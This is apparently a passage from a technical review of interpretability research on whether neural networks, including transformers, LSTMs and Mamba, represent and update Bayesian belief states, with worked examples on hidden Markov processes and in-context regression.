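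#### How flexible the map may be

The problem with flexible maps is general. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a method of searching a network for an algorithm's variables. The experimenter learns a reversible map from activations to variables, swaps the value of a variable between two runs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a strict version of this test, in which the prediction must hold for every pair of inputs.

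Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different hidden activations, which the reservoir effect would ensure. In an experiment on language models with random weights, their maps scored perfectly on a task of identifying a sentence's indirect object, although the models themselves could not do the task.

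Linear maps avoid this trivial success but miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. This suggests comparing how complex φ has to be before and after training, as a control for the coin experiment.

Flexibility is much less of a problem when φ translates counts into network states, because no function, however complex, can assign two different states to the same pair of counts. This direction is also a crude causal intervention, since it places a new state in the network and runs the readout from it. It is therefore the more informative part of the simulation test, and the networks matched the exact predictor less well in this direction.

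### Later tests of minimality

In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) used a baseline network that only stores its input. They trained small recurrent networks to estimate a drifting quantity from noisy readings over 40 steps. When the noise level is known, the exact solution is the Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a running estimate, weighting the two by their reliability. Here the noise level varied between sequences, and the networks had to infer it.

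Kalburge and Lengyel's baseline, which they call a copycat, held only the last 13 readings, enough to reproduce the filter's estimate almost perfectly. They then trained one large nonlinear probe to recover the exact posterior from a network's state, and others to recover individual past readings. If a state is both sufficient and minimal, the posterior should be easy to recover and the old readings should be hard to recover.

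The recurrent networks estimated the quantity accurately but failed both parts of the test. They lost some information about old readings, but less than an optimal filter would. The posterior was much harder to recover from their states than from the copycat's, and both measures worsened during training. Kalburge and Lengyel found the same pattern when they reduced the state from 13 numbers to 5, which is too few to store the readings that an accurate estimate needs. They concluded that the networks recode their inputs and do not represent posteriors.

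This result does not carry over directly to meta-trained predictors. The networks minimized squared error, which rewards a good estimate without measuring its uncertainty. The log loss that Mikulik and colleagues used also penalizes a forecast with the wrong spread. A network trained on squared error may discard parts of the posterior that are not needed for its output. Some of the extra information about past readings may also have been useful for inferring the noise level. Kalburge and Lengyel list the loss function among the factors that future work should vary.

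They also define a weaker standard, under which a network may keep extra information as long as the posterior is available in a simple linear form. A coin predictor would still be explicitly updating a statistic if it held the two counts along two directions and a trace of the latest toss along a third, which its readout ignores. On the filtering task, Kalburge and Lengyel found little evidence even of this weaker form.

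#### Where the compact statistic appears

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the simulation test on two versions of an agent that acts for reward. In the first, the whole network learned from reward. In the second, the memory learned only to predict the next observation and reward, under a penalty that limits how much its internal code can change from step to step. Both versions had a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow bottleneck layer.

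On a task with two slot machines of unknown payout, the exact state is four counts. The table gives the state dissimilarity in each direction after training.

| Layer | Network state to exact counts | Exact counts to network state |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layer, trained on reward | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Recurrent layer, trained on prediction | 0.007 | 0.214 |
| Bottleneck, trained on reward | 0.054 | 0.054 |
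| Bottleneck, trained on prediction | 0.018 | 0.008 |

Squared errors depend on the scale of the activations, so comparisons between layers are rough. But both recurrent layers show the asymmetry expected of a state that is sufficient but contains extra information, and training on prediction did not remove it. The errors were low in both directions only in the bottleneck of the prediction-trained version. The reward-trained bottleneck had the same size, so a narrow layer was not enough to produce this. The penalty also contributed, since removing it raised the error in translating the bottleneck's state into exact counts from 0.018 to 0.042.

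Kuo and colleagues also tested untrained networks and found the same reservoir effect. The untrained recurrent layers translated well into exact counts but scored poorly on the other measures.

Their results show that the choice of layer can affect the conclusion. Mikulik and colleagues examined only the LSTM's memory, so they could have missed a more compact statistic in the layer between that memory and the forecast. In the agents that Kuo and colleagues built, the bottleneck does not feed back into the memory. The network carries forward and updates a much more detailed record, from which it computes the compact statistic afresh at each step.

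## Belief states in networks trained on hidden Markov processes

Counts of heads and tails are enough to predict the flips of a coin with a fixed bias, but in a hidden Markov process the state to be inferred keeps changing. The process moves at random among several hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. At each step it also emits a visible symbol, with probabilities that depend on the hidden state. A predictor receives only the symbols, so the best it can do is track a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

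### The belief update

Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. State A then emits the symbol *a* with probability 0.8 and *b* with probability 0.2, and state B does the reverse.

The update has three steps: predict the next state with the transition probabilities, multiply by the likelihood of the observed symbol, and normalize. If the belief in each state starts at 0.5, the prediction step leaves it there. If *a* then appears, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for state A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for state B, so the belief in A is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. The next prediction step lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second *a* gives 0.592 for A and 0.052 for B, which raises the belief in A to about 0.92.

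Symbol counts are no longer enough to compute the belief, because an old symbol is weaker evidence about the present state than a recent one. After two *a*'s and one *b*, the belief in A is 0.56 if the *b* came last, 0.75 if it came second and 0.84 if it came first. The belief in A stays below 0.97 however long a run of *a*'s lasts, because the process may have just switched.

In matrix form, let T⁽ˣ⁾ hold the probability, for each pair of states, that a process in the first moves to the second and emits x. If the row vector η is the current belief and **1** is a column of ones, the new belief is

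η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The numerator covers the first two steps, and dividing by the denominator normalizes the result. The denominator is also the probability forecast for x before it appeared, so the forecast is a linear function of the belief. This makes it hard to tell whether a network represents the belief or only the forecast.

### The shape of the reachable beliefs

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For any number of states, the space of beliefs is called the probability simplex, which is a line segment when there are two states. Each symbol has a fixed rule for updating any belief, and the reachable beliefs are the points produced by applying these rules to the starting belief in every possible order.

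The reachable beliefs can form a fractal. If the two-state process stays in its current state with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the belief in A always lies between 0.73 and 0.86 after an *a*, and between 0.14 and 0.27 after a *b*. No sequence of symbols produces a belief between these two bands. The second-to-last symbol splits the upper band into 0.75–0.77 if it was *b* and 0.83–0.84 if it was *a*, and each earlier symbol splits every piece further. With the original 0.9, the two bands overlap. Other processes have only a finite number of reachable beliefs.

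Two different beliefs can give the same forecast for the next symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, by Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), illustrates this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. If the starting position in the cycle is unknown, observing 01 means that the random bit comes next. Observing 10 means that the next symbol is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. Both beliefs therefore give the next symbol an equal chance of being 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25 percent chance of being 0 in the second.

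An optimal recurrent network has to represent two beliefs differently if they give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones, just as it has to distinguish short and long records of coin flips that give the same forecast for the next flip. The theory does not require this of a transformer, because a transformer can access the earlier symbols at every step.

### Finding the fractal in a transformer

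Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two hidden Markov processes. Each network had four layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and read sequences of up to ten symbols. The only training objective was to predict the next symbol.

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own symbol with probability 0.85. The reachable beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. Shai and colleagues computed the exact belief for every possible input and fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations at the last layer to the three probabilities. The regression reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

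Two checks tested whether a projection from 64 dimensions might be flexible enough to produce a fractal from any data. When the beliefs were shuffled so that each input had the wrong one, the regression mapped every point to the center of the triangle. A regression fitted on 20 percent of the inputs, with the correct beliefs, recovered the beliefs for the other 80 percent almost as well. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

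Mess3 cannot be used to test whether the network represents more than its next forecast, because each forecast corresponds to exactly one belief through a linear map. The second process can be used for this test because many of its 36 reachable beliefs share a next-symbol forecast. It has five hidden states and repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

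Here no single layer contained the belief geometry, but a regression on the activations of all layers together recovered it. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between the forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues expected the last layer to lose distinctions that don't affect the next forecast, since it only has to produce that forecast. The result is still weaker than the one for Mess3, because combining layers gives the regression several times as many inputs to fit with, and no component of the network reads all the layers side by side as this regression does.

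A transformer can predict well without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues point to one with hand-set weights that solves the XOR process perfectly without a linear representation. They also say that they did not test whether their networks carry out Bayesian updates.

### How one attention layer replaces a recursive update

The exact update is a chain, in which the tenth belief requires the ninth. An attention layer has no such chain. It reads all the earlier positions at once and adds up what it finds, with weights that are never negative. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked what becomes of the belief update under this restriction. Their answer is the constrained update

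r_d = Pr(S_d) + Σ_s [Pr(S_d | z_s) − Pr(S_d)],

where S_d is the hidden state at position d, z_s is the symbol at position s, and the sum runs over all positions up to d. It starts from the belief before any symbols and adds one correction for each symbol. The correction is the shift that this symbol would cause if it were the only one observed.

In the two-state example, a single *a* raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.80, a correction of 0.30. This correction is multiplied by 0.8 at each later step, so it is 0.24 after one step. After two *a*'s, the constrained update therefore gives 0.5 + 0.30 + 0.24 = 1.04, which is too large to be a probability. The error arises because the second *a* partly duplicates the evidence from the first, but the sum counts it in full.

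| Symbols so far | Exact belief in A | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| aa | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| aaa | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| aab | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| aba | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| baa | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Attention can compute this sum easily, because each term is a fixed vector for the symbol multiplied by a factor that depends only on distance. For Mess3, this factor is multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step of distance, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states.

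Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 processes with many settings and found these ingredients in the trained networks. The attention weights fell off with distance at about the predicted rate and hardly depended on which symbols were present. The vectors that attention added to the residual stream formed three clusters, one per symbol, pointing toward the corners of a triangle. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal that differed visibly from the belief fractal and closely matched the prediction of the constrained equation.

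The second half of the layer, a small feed-forward network (MLP), makes this correction. It processes each position separately, stretching and compressing the intermediate fractal into the true belief geometry. In the two-state process, the equivalent correction would turn 1.04 into 0.92 and 1.23 into 0.95. Piotrowski and colleagues did not derive a formula for this warping.

The theory also predicted that a single attention head would not be enough when x exceeds one third. In that range 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol's correction changes sign at every step. At x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so a symbol that points to a state now is evidence against that state one step later. A single head cannot produce alternating signs because its attention weights are non-negative, but two heads can if their vectors point in opposite directions. One-head networks trained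 on such processes learned an incomplete geometry and forecast worse, while two-head networks learned the predicted arrangement.

This is stronger evidence about mechanism than a regression onto beliefs, because the theory predicted both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply, which are the computation itself. Piotrowski and colleagues used principal components to see the two fractals, so they did not fit the projection to the beliefs. But at the first two positions, the symbols' input vectors pointed the opposite way from the prediction, for reasons they do not yet understand. The intermediate geometry matched the prediction best when each state emitted its own symbol with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and deviated from it outside that range. In the Mess3 process that Shai and colleagues used, this probability is 0.85, and their network had four layers, so their network may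 work differently.

At each position, these one-layer networks compute a nearly exact Bayesian forecast by adding up separate pieces of evidence from the whole context and correcting the total. This differs from the textbook belief update, which revises the previous belief. Later positions cannot read an earlier position's finished belief, because it appears only after the network's single attention layer. The networks also do not search by generating and scoring candidate histories.

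### Other architectures and several hidden processes at once

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same geometry in simple recurrent networks and LSTMs as well as in transformers. Untrained networks with random weights fitted this geometry much worse, so the reservoir effect does not explain the match. Recurrent networks trained on reward also carry information about the belief state, according to *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022).

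The "quantum" in the title refers to the mathematics, not the hardware. The update formula still works when the entries of T⁽ˣ⁾ are not probabilities, as long as the forecasts it produces are valid probabilities. Some processes have a compact description of this kind even though an ordinary hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to generate them. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on two such processes and found that the activations mapped linearly onto the belief geometry of the compact description. This geometry fitted the activations better than that of the best ordinary model with a memory of three symbols.

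Realistic data would involve many hidden variables, and the size of a joint belief over them grows exponentially with their number. Five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so the joint belief varies in 242 dimensions. Because the processes are independent, a predictor can instead keep a separate belief about each one, which takes two dimensions per process, or ten in total.

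Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a joint belief about several hidden Markov processes or a separate belief about each. They merged the outputs of five processes into a single symbol from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing to indicate that the symbol had parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with an expected 135 for the joint belief. The beliefs about different processes occupied nearly perpendicular directions. Wider networks, which had enough room for the joint belief, gave similar results, and recurrent networks gave partly similar ones.

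They then replaced some of the symbols at random, which makes the exact beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so keeping a separate belief for each process loses information. At every noise level, the networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded into more. Early in training, such a network therefore tracks a simplified belief instead of the exact posterior. As with Mess3, each process's belief corresponds one-to-one to its next forecast, so these experiments cannot distinguish a representation of the belief from a representation of the forecast.

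### Whether the network uses the beliefs

Most of this evidence comes from linear regressions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) found that in the original Mess3 network, an ordinary regression recovers the beliefs from directions the network barely uses.

The cause is a known weakness of ordinary least-squares regression. Along each principal component of the activations, the regression assigns the weight

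w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of data points and λ is zero for ordinary regression. Suppose a prominent component has a variance of 5 and a covariance with the belief of 1. Its weight is 0.2. A component that barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, gets a weight of 10. Ridge regression uses a positive λ. If λ/n is 0.1, the first weight hardly changes and the second falls to 0.01.

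Emneby and colleagues compared the two kinds of regression on the network that Shai and colleagues trained. They moved the activations along the directions each regression found to install a chosen belief, then checked whether the output matched the forecast that belief implies. For reference, they also fitted directions to the results of interventions, regardless of how well beliefs could be decoded from those directions.

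| Directions | Error in decoding beliefs | Error in output after steering | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Reference (fitted to interventions) | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

The ordinary regression decoded beliefs best, but the directions it found had almost no effect on the output and were nearly perpendicular to the directions that did affect it. Emneby and colleagues saw the same pattern when they decoded people's birth years from the language model Llama-2-7B.

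This corrects the 2024 result without overturning it. The belief geometry is also present in directions that control the output and along which the activations vary a great deal, but a plain regression picks out other directions. Emneby and colleagues tested steering at the last step before the readout of a network trained on Mess3, where belief and forecast are interchangeable. Any network that forecasts Mess3 well must have directions there that control the forecast, so the test cannot show that beliefs play a part in the computation leading up to that point.

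The two are also hard to separate in later tests of other networks. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint behavior of two simple simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks represented a separate belief about each agent, which linear regression recovered with an R² of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different history. This moved the forecast about 98 percent of the way to the exact answer for the new combination, and partial replacements gave intermediate forecasts. A network that had stored a forecast for each history would not be expected to interpolate in this way. The intervention did not work well for some other pairs of agents.

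#### Language models and natural text

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on six open language models that had not been trained for the task. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov processes, and the models had to infer the process as well as its current state. After several thousand letters, their forecasts leveled off close to the optimum. Linear regression then recovered the exact beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

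These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because for most types of process, activations produced by letters with no long-range structure also scored surprisingly high. The main model's forecasts also typically matched those of a predictor that sees only the last four letters or so. Stronger evidence is that, for two of the four types of process, the activations carried more information about the belief than the exact next-letter forecast does, by about as much as the theory predicts.

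The interventions are less prone to the problem that Emneby and colleagues found, because Balcells and colleagues chose their directions with a regression that predicts activations from beliefs, rather than beliefs from activations. Such a regression cannot give a large weight to a component that barely varies. When they inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, in the final third of the layers, the models' forecasts shifted toward those the new belief implies. Inserting random beliefs did not produce this shift.

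A network can also score highly by recognizing the current state without knowing how states follow one another. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote ordinary prose while a hidden variable influenced its word choice. The variable had eight values arranged in a ring, and it usually stayed put and otherwise moved to a neighboring value. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the exact belief with an R² of 0.49. A control network reached 0.41 on the same documents, although it was trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other value at random. Most of the score therefore came from evidence in the words. The gap between the networks disappeared on passages before the variable's first move, where knowing the ring cannot help, so Jerpelea attributes the gap to what the first network had learned about the transitions.

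*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) presents a benchmark with stricter requirements. The transitions between states found in a transformer's activations must be correct on new data, and changing a state must produce the effect specific to that state. The benchmark also compares the trained network with an untrained one.

It is still unclear whether a network relies on the part of a belief that goes beyond the next forecast. Balcells and colleagues could change this part in language models and detect the change in later layers, but they leave unresolved whether it affects predictions at later positions. An experimenter could test this on the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, by overwriting the network's belief after 01 with the one that follows 10. Both beliefs give a 50–50 forecast for the next symbol. If that symbol is a 1, a network that carries its belief forward should give 0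 a probability of 0.5 for the symbol after that, while a network that recomputes its belief from the symbols, as the one-layer transformers do, should still give it a probability of 1.

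## Which updating operations different architectures can carry out

Most of the networks in the belief-state experiments learned from hidden processes that stayed the same throughout training, so their weights could store the transition probabilities. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) sets a harder problem by generating a new random task for every sequence. There are far too many possible tasks to memorize, and each has an exact posterior to compare the network with. The paper calls these tests "Bayesian wind tunnels".

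The first version of the paper compared transformers with feed-forward networks, which have neither attention nor recurrent memory. A later revision added LSTMs and Mamba, a selective state space model.

### Four tasks with exact answers

In the bijection task, the network has to learn a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings. It sees the pairs one at a time and predicts each output before seeing it. After three pairs, 17 outputs are left, and the exact forecast gives each of them a probability of 1/17.

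The second task is to track a hidden Markov process with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence has its own random transition and emission probabilities, given in a ten-token header at the start. The network has to use these probabilities in the belief update.

The other two tasks are linear regression and recall. In regression, the exact answer depends on past examples only through a few running sums. In recall, the network reads a list of paired items, then receives one item and must output its partner.

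Aggarwal and colleagues mainly measure the absolute gap, in bits, between the entropy of the network's forecast and that of the exact forecast, averaged over positions and sequences. A forecast that is uniform over n outputs has an entropy of log₂ n bits. After three pairs, the exact forecast is uniform over 17 outputs, so its entropy is 4.09 bits. If the network's forecast has an entropy of 4.10 bits, the gap is 0.01 bits. For recall they report accuracy, because the right answer is certain.

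Their claim that a network performs correct Bayesian inference "if and only if" its entropy matches the exact value at every position is too strong, because a wrong forecast can have the right entropy. After ten pairs, for example, a forecast that is uniform over the ten outputs already used has the right entropy, 3.32 bits, but is certain to be wrong. Training would quickly remove this error because its log loss is very large, but the KL divergence from the exact forecast would have measured it directly.

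### Three operations and four architectures

Aggarwal and colleagues divide Bayesian inference into three operations:

- Accumulation adds each piece of evidence to a running summary. In the bijection task, the summary is the set of outputs already used.
- Transport carries a belief forward as the hidden state changes, which the hidden Markov task requires before each new symbol.
- Binding retrieves a stored item by its content, as in recall.

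The table shows how each architecture did on the task that represents each operation. Figures in bits are entropy gaps.

| Architecture | Accumulation (bijection) | Transport (hidden Markov) | Binding (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | succeeds | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | succeeds | fails | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | fails |

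The paper concludes that transformers can carry out all three operations, that Mamba struggles only with binding, and that LSTMs can only accumulate. On recall, Mamba needed 2.5 times as many training epochs as the transformer. Mamba has to keep everything in a fixed-size state, while attention can look back at any earlier position.

The ranking on the hidden Markov task is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere gives the transformer's gap as 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the figure in the table. The smaller figure presumably comes from a different training run, and it would make the transformer's gap about 300 times smaller than Mamba's.

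The feed-forward network may have failed because it did not receive the earlier pairs. The paper says in one place that the network receives the whole context and in another that it processes each position alone. Its score suggests that it used no context. A network that always gives all 20 outputs equal probability has an average gap of 1.11 bits if inputs never repeat, as the paper specifies. If inputs are drawn at random and can repeat, the exact forecast becomes certain at each repeat, and the same network's gap rises to 1.85 bits, which is the reported figure. The paper also describes plots in which the entropy falls to near zero when an input reappears, so the test sequences probably contained repeats. In that case, the task requires some binding as well as accumulation.

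The LSTM scored only 0.5 percent on recall, which looks like a training failure. The paper gives the number of pairs as 16 in one place and 64 in another. A network that remembered only which partners had appeared, and guessed among them, would be right about 6 percent of the time with 16 pairs and 1.6 percent with 64.

The LSTM's failure on the hidden Markov task also conflicts with earlier results. Riechers and colleagues found belief geometry in LSTMs trained on hidden Markov processes, and the LSTMs of Genewein and colleagues nearly matched the exact predictors for coins whose bias changes partway through. Those networks could learn the dynamics once and store them in their weights. In this task, the LSTM had to read 50 probabilities from the header, hold them in memory and multiply its belief by them. It may therefore have failed because it couldn't use the stored numbers, a problem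 closer to binding than to transport.

Aggarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusions describe what each architecture achieved under standard training, and that better initialization or a wider search over settings might narrow the gaps. No other group appears to have published a replication or critique of the comparison as of October 2026.

### Sequences longer than those in training

The hidden Markov transformer was trained on sequences of 20 symbols. Its average gap was 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 at 30 symbols and 0.0288 at 50. The error grew smoothly with position and did not jump after position 20, and five training runs gave nearly identical curves. Randomly relabeling the hidden states made almost no difference.

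Aggarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. It is good evidence against a stored table, but the transformer has only nine layers. Information can pass through at most nine successive attention steps, so the network cannot update a belief 50 times in a row. It could instead gather evidence from many positions in parallel, as the one-layer networks of Piotrowski and colleagues do, or merge neighboring stretches of the sequence in pairs, which takes only six rounds for 50 symbols. Old symbols also carry little information about the current state, so a method that relies mostly on recent ones would stay accurate on longer sequences too.

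A model can score well at its training length and still fail on longer sequences. A variant trained without attention in the top two layers had a gap of 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, but 0.56 at 30 and 1.79 at 50. The entropy of a belief over five states cannot exceed 2.32 bits, so the variant's forecasts at 50 symbols were close to useless.

### What the keys and values contain

In an attention layer, each position produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The better a position's query matches another position's key, the more of that other position's value it receives. Aggarwal and colleagues examined these vectors in the bijection transformer and described a three-stage process.

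In the first layer, the keys for different inputs were nearly perpendicular, which would let later layers address each input separately. Removing one attention head in this layer hurt performance far more than removing any other. In deeper layers, attention narrowed from many positions to the keys that, according to the paper, correspond to outputs that were still possible. Finally, the attention outputs lay along a smooth curve, ordered by the entropy of the exact forecast. Between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps, this curve spread out and the forecasts improved, mainly at late positions, while the attention patterns hardly changed.

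Removing the head provides causal evidence that it matters, but the geometry of the keys is harder to interpret because random vectors in many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Each head's keys have 32 components, and the cosine between two random 32-component vectors is typically about 0.18 in magnitude, where zero means perpendicular. An untrained network's keys might therefore also be nearly perpendicular.

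The curve can also be explained more simply by position in the sequence, which a transformer receives as an input. If inputs never repeat, the exact entropy depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by position. The same problem affects the linear probes that Aggarwal and colleagues used to argue that the feed-forward parts of each layer do most of the numerical updating, since those probes also predicted entropy.

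On the hidden Markov task, Mamba's final-layer activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, although any network that outputs probabilities for five states needs to separate those states in its last layer. A linear model predicted the exact entropy from Mamba's activations with an R² of 0.40, compared with 0.004 for the LSTM, which matches their difference in performance. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), proposes how training produces such geometry in transformers and conjectures that the same dynamics occur in Mamba but not in LSTMs.

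### How much the exact match shows

A network can make every forecast correctly on the bijection task without representing a belief over bijections. It only has to give used outputs zero probability and divide the probability equally among the rest. If inputs can repeat, it also has to copy the earlier answer. Because these rules match Bayes' rule on every bijection, the test can't distinguish a network that weighs 2.4 × 10¹⁸ hypotheses from one that tracks which outputs have been used, though it does rule out memorized tasks. Tracking used outputs is far more plausible in a network with 2.7 million parameters.

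For the hidden Markov task, the paper gives the network's target as the probability of each hidden state in one passage and as the next symbol in another. The scores fit the hidden-state version, because they compare the network's entropy with the entropy of the exact belief, and a perfect forecast of the next symbol would generally have a different entropy. Training therefore probably taught the network to output the belief itself. Shai and colleagues trained their networks only to predict the next symbol, so finding beliefs inside them was more informative. In the hidden Markov task, the header also supplied the transition and emission probabilities, so the network had to infer the current state but not the process.

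"Exact" describes the accuracy loosely. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's gap on bijections was 0.003 bits, thousands of times larger than single-precision rounding errors, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe it as smaller than numerical noise at that precision. They also limit the claim of exact inference to posteriors that factorize over the sequence, which a network can build up one observation at a time.

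The paper presents its results as the first empirical proof that transformers can produce exact Bayesian posteriors, but earlier work had already compared networks' outputs with known answers. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) reported that transformers can do full Bayesian inference for common statistical models.

#### Recovering the belief from generated data

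Nagler and Rügamer proposed using long runs of generated data to measure a PFN's uncertainty. These runs can also recover the posterior behind a network's forecasts. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, tried this on a transformer trained on coin tosses, recording the share of heads in each completed run. With no tosses given, the shares closely followed the uniform training prior. After 32 tosses with 5 heads, they followed the exact posterior.

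The method identifies the belief that the forecasts imply, but a network could produce the same forecasts from stored counts without representing that belief.

### Choosing between classes of hypotheses

In the bijection task, every sequence follows the same kind of rule. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested whether a transformer can also infer which kind of rule applies. Two of them worked on the original experiments, so this is not an independent check.

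In one version, each sequence comes either from a random bijection of 16 numbers or from a rotation, with equal probability. A rotation adds the same shift to every number and wraps around at 16. The first pair doesn't help distinguish the two classes because any first output fits some rotation. If the sequence comes from a rotation, the first pair determines the second output, whereas a random bijection gives that output a probability of 1/15. If the second pair fits the same rotation, the odds are therefore 15 to 1 in favor of a rotation, a probability of 0.94. The exact forecast for the third output averages the forecasts of the two classes, weighted by their probabilities, so excluding used outputs is no longer enough to compute it.

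The next table gives the entropy gaps, in bits, for transformers with about 2.8 million parameters. An involution swaps symbols in pairs, so applying it twice returns the original symbol. A 3-cycle permutation rotates symbols in groups of three.

| Classes to distinguish | Symbols with fixed meanings | Symbols relabeled in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations or any bijection | 0.12 | 1.28 |
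| Multiplication by a constant or any bijection | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Involutions or any bijection | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involutions or 3-cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Polynomials of degree 1 to 5 or any bijection | 1.05–1.42 | – |

The result extends to choosing between some classes, but not all. Relabeling does no harm when the network can recognize the class by matching symbols, as with involutions. Rotations require arithmetic, and the network never learned to do arithmetic on symbols whose meanings changed, even though a header gave their order. A network with 316 million parameters also failed. A network trained only to read the header was 100 percent accurate, while one that had to read it and then add a shift was 18.6 percent accurate, where chance is 6.25 percent.

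Even fixed meanings did not help with polynomials. On degree-1 polynomials, which multiply by one constant and add another, a network with 25 million parameters did no better than the small one. Dalal and colleagues leave open whether other training methods would work. They did not try a gradual curriculum or longer training on polynomials, although the rotation network, when trained without a curriculum, made no progress on choosing the class for 80,000 steps and then suddenly succeeded.

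The network failed on polynomials, where the probability it implicitly gave to the structured class was wrong by 0.87 to 0.91 on average. It still eliminated outputs that had already been used, much as if arbitrary bijections were the only possibility. It had learned roughly the right forecasts for a simpler prior than the one that generated its training data.

The mechanism inside the successful networks is still unknown. Dalal and colleagues inferred the class probabilities from the forecasts and did not probe these networks for them. For involutions, they suggest that an attention head could check whether the current input appeared earlier as an output and, if so, retrieve its partner. The network would still have to weigh this answer against the alternative class, but the evidence accumulates in large steps. In one worked example, a single successful check raises the exact probability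 of an involution from 0.55 to 0.95. The checks also came at regular points in each sequence, and Dalal and colleagues note that randomizing those points would exclude a rule based on position.

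## Attention layers as iterative solvers

In linear regression, a network can easily collect a few running sums from the evidence, but it has to solve a system of equations to turn them into a forecast. A standard way to solve a large system is to start with a rough answer, measure how far off it is, correct it and repeat. Each layer of a transformer revises the vector it receives from the previous layer, so it could in principle carry out one round of correction.

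### One gradient step per layer

Suppose every label is the input multiplied by an unknown weight w, and the context contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The right weight is 2. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves w in the direction that reduces the squared error:

w ← w + (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ,

where N is the number of examples and η is the step size. With η = 0.2, the weight goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, and its error halves at each step.

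After the first step, the forecast for a query x is (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢx), a sum that weights each label in proportion to the product of its input and the query. A linear attention layer computes the same sum if its keys and queries hold the inputs and its values hold the labels. Linear attention omits the softmax, which normally makes attention weights positive and scales them to add up to one.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how to stack such layers so that each one performs a gradient step. The network never stores w. Instead, each layer subtracts from every label the part that the latest step has explained. After the first step, the two examples become (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the next layer takes a gradient step on what is left. The query position adds up the corrections. A construction that Akyürek, Schuurmans and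 colleagues published at about the same time needs a chain of layers for a single step.

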